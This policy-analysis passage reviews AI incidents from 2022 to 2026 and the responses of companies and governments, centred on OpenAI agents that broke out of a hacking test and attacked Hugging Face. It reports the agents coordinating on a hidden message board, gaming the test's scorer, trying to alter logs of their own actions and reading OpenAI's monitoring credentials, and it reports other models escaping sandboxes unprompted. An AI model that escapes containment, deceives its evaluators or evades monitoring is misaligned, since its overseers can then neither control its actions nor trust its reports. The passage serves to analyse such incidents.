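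But much of this support existed before July. In a Fox News poll from December 2025, 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach over rapid development. They split almost evenly over whether the industry (28%), the states (26%) or Congress (24%) should oversee AI. By September, about 4 in 10 adults trusted neither party on the issue, so neither had an obvious electoral reason to act. If q is low, a lack of public support is probably not the main reason, and another incident that raises support by a few points may change little. An incident would do more if it led people to base their votes on the issue or settled who should oversee AI.

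Polls are an even weaker guide to what people would accept after a disaster, because people predict their own reactions poorly. In the threshold game with the widest uncertainty, most players paid less than they had pledged. The 2023 forecasters also had trouble predicting their reactions. The concerned group's median implied after ten minutes' thought that two escalating disasters would make them more worried, but after an hour it implied that the same disasters would make them less worried. Some may have reasoned that governments would finally act after a disaster people survived, as several forecasters did on the question about evaluators.

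## AI incidents from 2022 to 2026 and which of them were taken as warnings

Polls measure how worried people are about AI but rarely identify which event worried them. Comparing the main events since late 2022 partly shows which ones did, because some incidents drew far less attention than the July 2026 breach despite doing more damage.

### ChatGPT's release as a policy window

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and about 100 million people were using it two months later. The release harmed hardly anyone, so it was a display of capability rather than an accident. But officials and the public learned of it at almost the same time, as they do with Birkland's focusing events, and anyone who doubted what experts said about AI could try ChatGPT themselves.

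Political activity followed quickly. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter to call for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In May hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By early November President Biden had ordered developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government, and 28 countries, including the United States and China, had acknowledged at a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain that AI could do catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States also set up institutes to test AI systems.

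Which responses lasted depended largely on what was ready when the policy window opened, as Kingdon's theory predicts. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, so legislators could add rules for general-purpose models to a bill they were already debating, and those rules became binding law. Biden's order was not backed by legislation, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. The proposed pause had no means of enforcement, and no major laboratory adopted it. Within a year, an event without victims had produced new institutions but no limit on how capable AI systems could become.

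Some people argued in 2023 that a pause would be more useful later, once AI was good enough to help with research on making AI safe. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that they were right and that the time for a pause has now come. It adds that countries and companies will need a long time to arrange a coordinated slowdown, so they will be too late if they start only when they need one. If so, perhaps the worst failure of 2023 was that governments did so little to prepare for a slowdown they might want later.

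### Incidents that drew little response

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude Code tool to automate 80–90% of the work in a spying campaign. It attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The roughly 30 targets included technology and finance companies, chemical manufacturers and government bodies, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). The story made newspaper front pages, but *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an August 2026 essay, says the urgency had gone within a month. The biggest response in Washington was a congressional hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing.

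The essay allows two excuses for this: people still had to guide Claude through the campaign, and the effects were too small for the public to notice. It argues that later events should have removed both.

The breach of nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026 had much larger effects. An attacker used Claude and ChatGPT, and AI did about 75% of the work. The victims included the tax and elections authorities, and in Jalisco the attacker gained administrative control of the infrastructure that runs the state's computer systems. The attacker stole hundreds of millions of records, including taxpayers' finances, sensitive details about government employees, and the personal information of domestic violence victims.

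The attacker also used Claude to break into Mexico's third-largest municipal water utility. The security firm Dragos reported in May that the attacker had shown no earlier interest in the equipment that physically runs the utility. Claude identified that equipment as a valuable target without being asked and worked out a possible way to reach it. The attempt failed, but if it had succeeded, Claude's suggestion could have led to physical damage.

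Other events showed AI acting with less human help. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it reported that the model was very good at exploiting known weaknesses to escape its sandbox. Mythos had reached the open internet and, without being told to, posted on public web pages. On 1 July the security firm Sysdig described JadePuffer, a ransomware operation still at large. Forensic evidence suggested that JadePuffer was the first documented attacker to automate its work from start to finish. The essay claims that even most people in AI policy missed Sysdig's report.

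The essay's judgements about attention are impressions and do not rest on a count of articles or hearings. The essay also weakens its case slightly by treating the incidents as a group, because no single incident ruled out both excuses, and in June 2026 people could still blame human attackers or wait for a real victim. The Mexican breach did great damage, but a human attacker was behind it. Mythos posted online without instruction, but the essay mentions no victim. The essay cites JadePuffer only as a sign of autonomy, and criminals had presumably set it to work.

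### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke out while taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. The company had turned off many of the safeguards it uses in public products to see what the models could do without them. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, also took part. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they turned a shared software system into a secret message board, where they exchanged discoveries and divided up the work.

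OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. | The leaders who handle the July outage do not learn what this meant. |
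| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff trace it to agents using the message board. | On-call staff decide that the test can continue. |
| 4–8 July | Heavy agent activity causes an outage. | The security team opens an incident on 5 July, repairs the system, clears the message board by accident, and restarts the tests. |
| 8–13 July | Agents rebuild the board and break into Hugging Face. | Nobody at OpenAI notices. |
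| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by autonomous AI agents. | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is safe. |
| 19–20 July | An alert flags unusual use of credentials. | Investigators find the agents and connect them to the Hugging Face attack. |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly admits that its models were responsible. | |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report and calls the incident a "warning shot". | |

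The June alert came two weeks before the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. By then some OpenAI staff knew about the message board and some had seen agents on the internet, but the people who dealt with the July outage treated it as an ordinary security problem. People inside the company had information about the danger eight weeks before the public heard of it. OpenAI concedes that it should have acted sooner on some of the early signals.

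Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behavior between 7 and 13 July, a period that OpenAI chose. They counted about 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages on the message board, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. According to Axios, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took complete control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into accounts at other companies. Then they attacked OpenAI's own network and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

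The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. People misunderstood this motive at first, and the day after the disclosure Fortune (2026) described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test. Greenblatt (2026), Redwood's chief scientist, explains that the agents already had a way to produce an accepted answer to any task, which they had found within four hours. Their reasoning logs show that most of their later work went into making the cheating look legitimate. They also tried to alter the records of their own actions. All of this was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they were trying to defeat.

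The corrected account is more worrying than the first because the agents were trying to deceive the system that judged them, not just looking up answers. The correction appeared five weeks after the disclosure, and by then many people had decided what the incident meant.

### What the breach was evidence of

The day after the disclosure, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) described the debate the breach had set off about how far AI agents can act on their own. Many people quickly took the breach as a sign that developers were losing control. Common Dreams quoted the researcher Theo Bearman calling it "a quintessential warning shot". OpenAI was slower to call it a warning shot. On 24 July it told Fortune (2026) that the incident was "unprecedented" and marked an important moment for AI safety. Its August account went further, presenting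 the breach as evidence that capable agents can take dangerous actions no human directed.

The agents' logs partly support this reading. One agent stopped because it reasoned that attacking a real company was outside its task. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as permission and carried on. Other agents refused to take part, and a few took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. Nobody at OpenAI was directing the agents or knew what they were doing, which is loss of control in the plain sense. But the agents were trying to get a good score on a test, and the published accounts do not describe them seeking lasting independence or power.

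The specialists cited in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* thought the breach met OpenAI's definition of a "critical" cyber capability. OpenAI's policy requires it to halt further development at that level. The definition covers a model that can find and use unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The agents did find and use unknown flaws, but even though OpenAI had written the threshold in advance, it is debatable whether they did so in enough well-defended systems to meet it.

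Others blamed the company rather than the technology. The security expert Marcus Hutchins said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI had been "completely reckless" in weakening the models' safeguards, testing them in a leaky environment and failing to watch them. OpenAI had also told the model to pursue advanced attacks, so the model's attack is hardly surprising.

OpenAI's own findings support much of this criticism. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. Its monitors for models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if they had been running during the original test. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that training had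 sometimes rewarded the models for exploiting their surroundings.

Negligence and loss of control are compatible, as Platformer argues. OpenAI is responsible for what its models do, and it was not fully in control of them. Stricter testing rules might be enough if the main problem was carelessness, but they will work only for a while if it was the models. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect similar incidents as agents become more capable, even with better security controls.

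Some people dismissed the affair as publicity. Johannes Klingebiel, who researches media in Bavaria, thought the talk of a model "going rogue" moved the blame from the company to the machine and made the product look impressive. Heather Ceylan, who runs security at the software company Box, found the joint announcement by OpenAI and Hugging Face "a little too clean" because both companies came out of it well. Hugging Face also benefits when companies use AI models that anyone can download, and it stressed that it had analysed the attack with a Chinese model of this kind after leading American models refused to help. Some commentators then credited the Chinese model with defending the company, although the model had only examined the records afterwards and had not identified the culprit.

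These are good reasons to distrust the companies' framing, but they don't show that the breach was harmless or staged. OpenAI lost control of its models, attacked a partner, failed to notice for days, and then paused some of its training. The Astral Codex Ten post considers the pause strong evidence against a stunt, because a company would be unlikely to invent an incident that delayed its own products. Its author promises to admit being wrong if OpenAI turns out to have needed the pause anyway.

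Another group accepted the facts but saw little reason for alarm. According to the post, the economist Tyler Cowen took the limited damage as a sign that such attacks may not be so bad. The post replies that someone whose early cancer causes only a mild cough should not conclude that cancer is mild. The breach showed that AI agents will sometimes attack outside companies on their own, and people already had other evidence of how much harm hacking can do.

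The reply is also persuasive because the agents largely achieved their goal at Hugging Face. The limited damage therefore reflects what they were looking for rather than the strength of the defenses. Agents trying to destroy data might have done much more harm with the same access. Still, Cowen's argument shows how a near miss can reassure people, much as the harmless hurricanes did in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments.

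People who had worried about AI for years were surprised for the opposite reason. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". The post calls this puzzling, because Altman had read the literature on AI risk and should have expected something of the kind. According to the post, the reaction still gives some hope, since people who ignore a predictable problem until it happens may at least respond then, though with a superintelligent system they probably wouldn't get the chance.

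### Similar incidents at other companies

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found three cases in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests. It reported a fourth on 9 September. In an assessment that month, Anthropic explained that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. It still judged their behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* considered the first three cases less serious than OpenAI's because, on the public evidence, Claude had not discovered a new software flaw.

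Meta revealed its own case on 6 August. In September, Google confirmed one too, and The Indian Express reported that Gemini had hacked three companies.

Anthropic's first three cases had already happened when OpenAI made its disclosure, but the public had no way of knowing. The lack of reported incidents in early July was weak evidence of safety, because nobody had properly searched the records. Incidents were also more common than a reader of the headlines would have thought. METR has recorded 44 cases in which leading companies' agents fabricated results, escaped from tests or did things their users had not wanted, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

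The sequence is also relevant to whether similarity among AI systems helps people recognize a warning. Anthropic looked for the same fault in its own models instead of treating the breach as a rival's problem, and it found something close. That made it harder to blame one unusually careless company.

### A military near miss that drew less alarm

On 18 September CNN reported an incident that could have done far more harm. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) dates it to the spring, during the American war with Iran. The false intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military began preparing to intercept it.

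*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarizes CNN's reporting, which drew on four people familiar with the episode. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report, which made it look like ordinary work. Military aircraft were already in the air, and two of the four sources said armed personnel were preparing to board. Officials then re-examined the intelligence, found the error and called off the operation.

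CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon and the command responsible for the Pacific did not answer its questions, and all four sources were anonymous. No one boarded the ship, so American and Chinese forces did not confront each other. One source thought the episode had "almost started a war", but nobody knows how China would have responded to a boarding.

Ten days later, Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complained that hardly anyone seemed to care. Biddle contrasted this indifference with the panic over rogue AI, and compared the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents to a guided missile that veers off course after people launch it. In Biddle's view, vague stories about machines with bad intentions had drawn attention away from a real path to nuclear war.

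Biddle is right that the possible harm was greater, although much more would have to happen for a boarding to lead to human extinction. The two kinds of incident also reveal different dangers. In the ship episode, people trusted a chatbot that was wrong, and a final human check caught the mistake. The episode suggests that armed forces should verify information from AI, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone could control a much more capable system. The July breach was the more relevant warning for deciding whether to act early or wait.

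### Why people noticed the July breach

*What Makes a Warning Shot?* suggests that the July breach was taken as a warning, when so many earlier incidents were not, because it made a good story and companies with authority stressed its importance. Novelty and the gradual accumulation of incidents are two other possible explanations. The table sets out the evidence for testing these explanations.

| Event | What happened | Who disclosed it | AI's part | Notice |
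|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | New abilities, with almost no harm | OpenAI, by releasing it | Complete | Very great |
| State-linked hacking, reported November 2025 | Spying aimed at about 30 organizations | Anthropic, in a dedicated report | 80–90% of the work, under human direction | Front pages, then little |
| Mexican agencies, December 2025 to February 2026 | Theft of hundreds of millions of records | Security firms | About 75% of the work, under human direction | Little |
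| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Escape from a test environment | Anthropic, in a 244-page document | Complete once the test began | Little |
| JadePuffer, July 2026 | Ransomware attacks | Sysdig | Apparently complete, for criminals | Specialist outlets |
| OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | Break-in at a real company | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Complete once the test began | Very great |
| Chinese ship, reported September 2026 | Boarding called off at a late stage | Anonymous sources, through CNN | An error that people passed on | Much less, according to Biddle |

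A good story clearly helps. The essay criticizes AI policy specialists for relying on graphs of rising capability, which mean little to officials who know almost nothing about computers. Agents that escape, meet on a secret message board and cheat in an exam are much easier to picture. But a good story is not enough if Biddle and the essayist are right about how little attention the ship episode and the Mythos breakout received. The ship episode had armed troops, a supposed nuclear cargo and two nuclear powers, and the story of Mythos breaking out was fairly similar to the July one.

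The source's authority explains more of the pattern. The details of the Mexican case came from little-known security firms, and the Pentagon said nothing about the ship. Anthropic disclosed Mythos's escape, but deep inside a long technical document, so it apparently matters whether a company draws attention to an incident, not only whether it admits it. Even then, the attention may not last. Anthropic publicized the Chinese campaign prominently and it made front pages, but officials soon moved on.

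Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July offers a closer test because it concerned the same attack. The company said then that autonomous AI agents were responsible from start to finish, yet the main demands from legislators and state officials came only after OpenAI's admission five days later. OpenAI had greater authority, but it also added the crucial fact that there had been no human attacker. Five days is also a short time in which to judge the reaction to the first announcement, so this test cannot show whether legislators and officials responded to who was speaking or to what was said.

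The best argument that the incident was new is probably that no human attacker was behind it. By July, AI systems had already escaped sandboxes and hacked with little human help, but as far as the public knew, none had broken into an outside company without anyone wanting it to. People could no longer use the easiest dismissal of the earlier incidents, that criminals or spies had merely found a better tool. They could still blame a careless firm, and many did.

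Accumulation alone is a weaker explanation. If each incident had made people readier to notice the next, JadePuffer should have attracted a lot of attention, because Sysdig described it only three weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. Incidents that hardly anyone heard about could not have prepared the public. They became useful later, when the July breach led people to look back at them and Anthropic to search its records. Accumulation may therefore work mostly in reverse, with one recognized event leading people to see earlier ones as warnings.

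Politics probably helped too, although the essay does not discuss it. Altman was in Washington the week after the disclosure to argue for the quick release of OpenAI's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Companies were also arguing over whether governments should restrict models that anyone can download, and within days Nvidia had used the breach to launch an alliance of more than 40 organizations in favour of open tools. Several groups with opposed aims had a reason to keep talking about the incident, which was not obviously true of the theft of Mexican tax records.

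There are too few events to tell how much each of these factors contributed. But if the messenger matters as much as the essay suggests, w depends partly on decisions inside AI companies, because an incident that its developer plays down may never work as a warning. Axios reported that after OpenAI's disclosure, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company and other state attorneys general asked it to preserve internal documents. That gives other companies a reason to say less. Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed their own cases anyway, but people were already looking for such cases by then.

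## What companies and governments did after July 2026

By late July 2026, officials and the public knew that AI agents had broken into Hugging Face with no human attacker behind them. Since the warning had come and people had connected it to AI, the remaining unknown in the simple model was q, the chance that a timely warning produces effective coordination. The next five months are the closest thing yet to a test of q.

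One case is not enough to estimate a probability, and much of what followed the breach had other causes. The table therefore shows separately what each step requires and how closely sources connect it to the breach.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Does it bind anyone? | Link to the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–August | OpenAI pauses some training | No, OpenAI chose to | Direct |
| 28 July | Staff of rival companies publish "Pacing the Frontier" | No | Partial: the main concern is older |
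| Early August | White House and AI companies discuss government review of new models | Unknown: the terms are secret | Unclear |
| 7 August | Axios reports that OpenAI is slowing its Astra model | No | OpenAI treats it as separate |
| Early September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an investigation | No, it began with a request | Direct |
| September | United States and China announce a dialogue and an incident channel | No known limits on AI | None stated |
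| 28 September | Reuters reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | No | Indirect |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord | No | Sources tie it to the run of incidents |
| 30 September | Senate hearing on rogue AI | No | Direct |
| October | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirms subpoenas | Yes, to hand over information | Partial |
| November | Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen | No | None stated |
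| 30 November | OpenAI's leaders propose limits on capability | No | Indirect |
| 3 December | White House sets dates for the Accord | No | Through the Accord |

The FTC's subpoenas are the only step here known to carry legal force, and they require companies to disclose information, not to slow down.

### OpenAI's pause and the models it held back

OpenAI responded most directly, by stopping reinforcement learning on the newest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company's largest planned runs were still on hold, while smaller runs, other research and product work continued.

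The pause applied to the right stage of training. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorized messages between agents both became more common during a reinforcement learning run that helped produce the main model in the breach. The company now requires software to monitor the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when the model uses tools in this kind of training or in tests. In June, staff let the test continue after an alert. Staff who receive the most serious alerts are now expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

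OpenAI said the work came at great cost. Experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the breach probably cost $4 million to $15 million, not counting the delay to research.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the pause as a good sign. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argued that pacing means giving laboratories enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether voluntarily or because they have to, rather than delaying by a fixed amount. Axios doubted that either OpenAI or Anthropic would reliably take that time under market pressure. It also listed several senior safety and ethics staff who had recently left OpenAI, including the head of safety systems.

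Such restraint can be temporary. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but it weakened the promise in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios thought Astra might be the first model whose release a leading laboratory had slowed because of its hacking ability. OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the breach, so the company might have slowed the release even if the breach had not happened.

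The delay was short. OpenAI announced Astra in early September, and Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* appeared the next day. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had not met company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorized tasks.

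Shelving a nearly finished product was a real sacrifice for OpenAI. The breach probably contributed to the decision, because the product's faults resembled those of the July agents and OpenAI had since promised stricter alignment requirements throughout a model's life. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so users got a stronger and presumably safer model only a few weeks late, and competitors had little time to take advantage.

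### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted responsibility, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They said society might need to buy time, but every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back an international project to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing AI development as it becomes automated.

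The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that many of them did not want a pause but wanted the option of one (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement is the clearest example of the position described earlier as building a brake and waiting to use it.

The list had 1,134 signatures on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. The total soon reached 1,224. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, was conspicuously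 absent.

A rough count in the same post, which takes employee numbers from LinkedIn, suggests that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. If the breach had been the main reason to sign, OpenAI's employees might have signed at the highest rate. Anthropic's staff may have been more worried before the breach, or found it easier to sign after their chief executive had.

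Other evidence also suggests that the letter was in preparation before the breach became public. The letter is about automated research, not agents that escape from tests. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Anthropic had called on 4 June for a globally coordinated way to pause, and that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language. Two non-profits helped to organize it. A week would have been a short time to get rivals to agree on a text and to collect more than 1,100 signatures. The breach probably brought more signatures and far more attention to an effort that would have existed without it.

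The signers agreed on the need for tools but not on how to use them. Dean Ball signed as OpenAI's head of strategic futures and has objected to a ban on superintelligence. He wrote that most signers he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace "still much faster than even today's rate" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*). Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thought the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development.

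The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports other reservations among the signers. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he thought a plan was better than panic in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, preferred that laboratories design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

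Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter understated the danger. He argued that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin a statement by praising its potential to improve commuting. He also doubted that the "security measures" in the letter could hold back a machine that was improving itself. Mowshowitz replied that the vague wording was deliberate and probably necessary to get so many important signatures.

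Both can be right. The wording let people who disagree about the danger ask for the same preparations, which is useful while the brake does not exist. But it also postpones the argument about when to use the brake, so the signers' strategy was much less clear than their agreement on preparing.

### From a slowdown to agreed limits

In early October, attendees at The Curve, an annual conference of AI executives, officials and non-profit leaders, discussed limits on how capable a model could be. Newton (2026) wrote in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* that existential risk seemed more urgent there than in earlier years because of the continuing fallout from the breach and recent blog posts from within the industry.

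OpenAI then made the idea more specific. On 23 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits with perplexity as the shared measure, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity is a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. A week later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that laboratories agree on limits and raise them only after showing that adequate safeguards exist, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

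A known threshold helped groups cooperate in the experiments on shared disasters. An agreed limit on a number that every laboratory can calculate would at least make it clear who had exceeded it. Laboratories would still have to decide how much risk to accept when they set the limit, because the number wouldn't show where the danger begins.

Perplexity may also be the wrong measure. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it any better at predicting text. OpenAI saw cheating increase during reinforcement learning before the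 breach, so a limit that shifted effort there might encourage the behaviour that caused the alarm.

Still, two competitors were arguing in public about how to measure a limit, and one had given the other some of the figures it would need. Neither had agreed to stop at any particular value, and a limit between only these two would not cover Google, Meta, SpaceX or the Chinese developers.

### Congress, the states and the FTC

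Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to Altman in early September and gave OpenAI until 1 October to provide internal communications and technical details. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Hawley accused the company of leaving important facts out of its August report and giving the outside investigators too little access.

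The letter also cited newer warnings. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who made the earlier argument about near-identical AI systems and now leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was above 10%. Days later, Amodei said the industry should slow down. He warned that without better safeguards, large groups of AI agents could be capable of seizing control of the internet within six to twelve months (ABC News, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026). By then the breach was one of several reasons for Congress to pay attention, although Amodei's example sounds much like a larger version of the breach.

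Altman declined an invitation to the subcommittee's hearing on 30 September. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes the breach as the hearing's central example. "These are our warning shots," Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organization Apollo Research told senators. He expected that laboratories could have fully automated AI researchers within two years. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that companies might never report many incidents publicly.

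Discussion of remedies focused on liability. Hawley suggested that developers should pay for damage their AI causes. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, said negligence and product liability laws might already apply, but that criminal laws often depend on proving human intent, which is difficult when an AI agent acts alone. He asked lawmakers to consider strict liability, which holds developers responsible even without fault, for cases where agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure.

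Liability could make companies more careful even if people disagree about how dangerous AI is. It does much less to prevent a catastrophe that would leave no working courts or cause damages far beyond what any company could pay.

Senators disagreed more about China than about the facts of the breach. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said that China would not pause if America did. Gary Peters, a Democrat, felt caught between the danger and the competition with China. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, questioned whether China's government, which controls its internet so tightly, would let AI agents operate freely.

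A lawsuit could produce a binding order before Congress passes a law. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group is asking only for an injunction to stop OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, not for money. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". Even if the group won everything it asked for, the injunction would mostly forbid what is already illegal, but OpenAI would risk contempt of court if it ignored the order.

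The FTC's inquiry had begun during the summer. CBS News reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, and Axios later reported that it had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and privacy. Anthropic warned investors that the inquiry could lead to high costs and changes to how it designs its models. The FTC could act under existing law without waiting for Congress, but it usually deals with unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, not loss of control over AI.

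State attorneys general responded to the breach by demanding documents. Eight attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October, but the breach was not their main reason, if it was a reason at all. According to Tech Policy Press, they alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice and failed to discourage suicide. Florida had brought a similar case in June. Counting every action against an AI company since July as a response to the breach would therefore overstate its effect.

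### The White House Accord

The Trump administration was already restricting AI before the breach. It became concerned in April, when Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos could find security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. Nolan reports that in the two months before the letter, Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Few published rules governed these measures.

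In early August officials met the leading laboratories to discuss a framework under which companies would submit powerful new models for government review 30 days before release. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that the administration decided not to publish the framework or say which companies and models it would cover. A secret review might catch a dangerous model, but rival companies and foreign governments cannot confirm that everyone faces the same rules.

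The public response came on 29 September, when Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out four layers of protection:

- Controls inside each company to monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and to keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
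- An internal team to check that those controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board to oversee the other three.

The Accord's passage on hacking followed disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and is the clearest sign that the incidents influenced the document. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the whole Accord as Washington's response to an alarming series of safety failures. The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves, though the text acknowledges that laws might eventually be sensible. Amodei called the Accord only "a start".

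The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December. Each company has now agreed that by the end of the year it will form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and will aim to have its board committee meet. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

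The schedule also has companies hiring auditors a month before the standards are due. Because those standards are internal, a company with weak ones could pass its audit fairly easily. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies would first announce how they planned to implement the controls, which should at least let outsiders compare their plans.

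The Accord deals better with carelessness than with growing capability. Its controls might well have caught the agents in July, but the Accord lets companies keep building stronger models at any speed, even if those controls eventually stop working.

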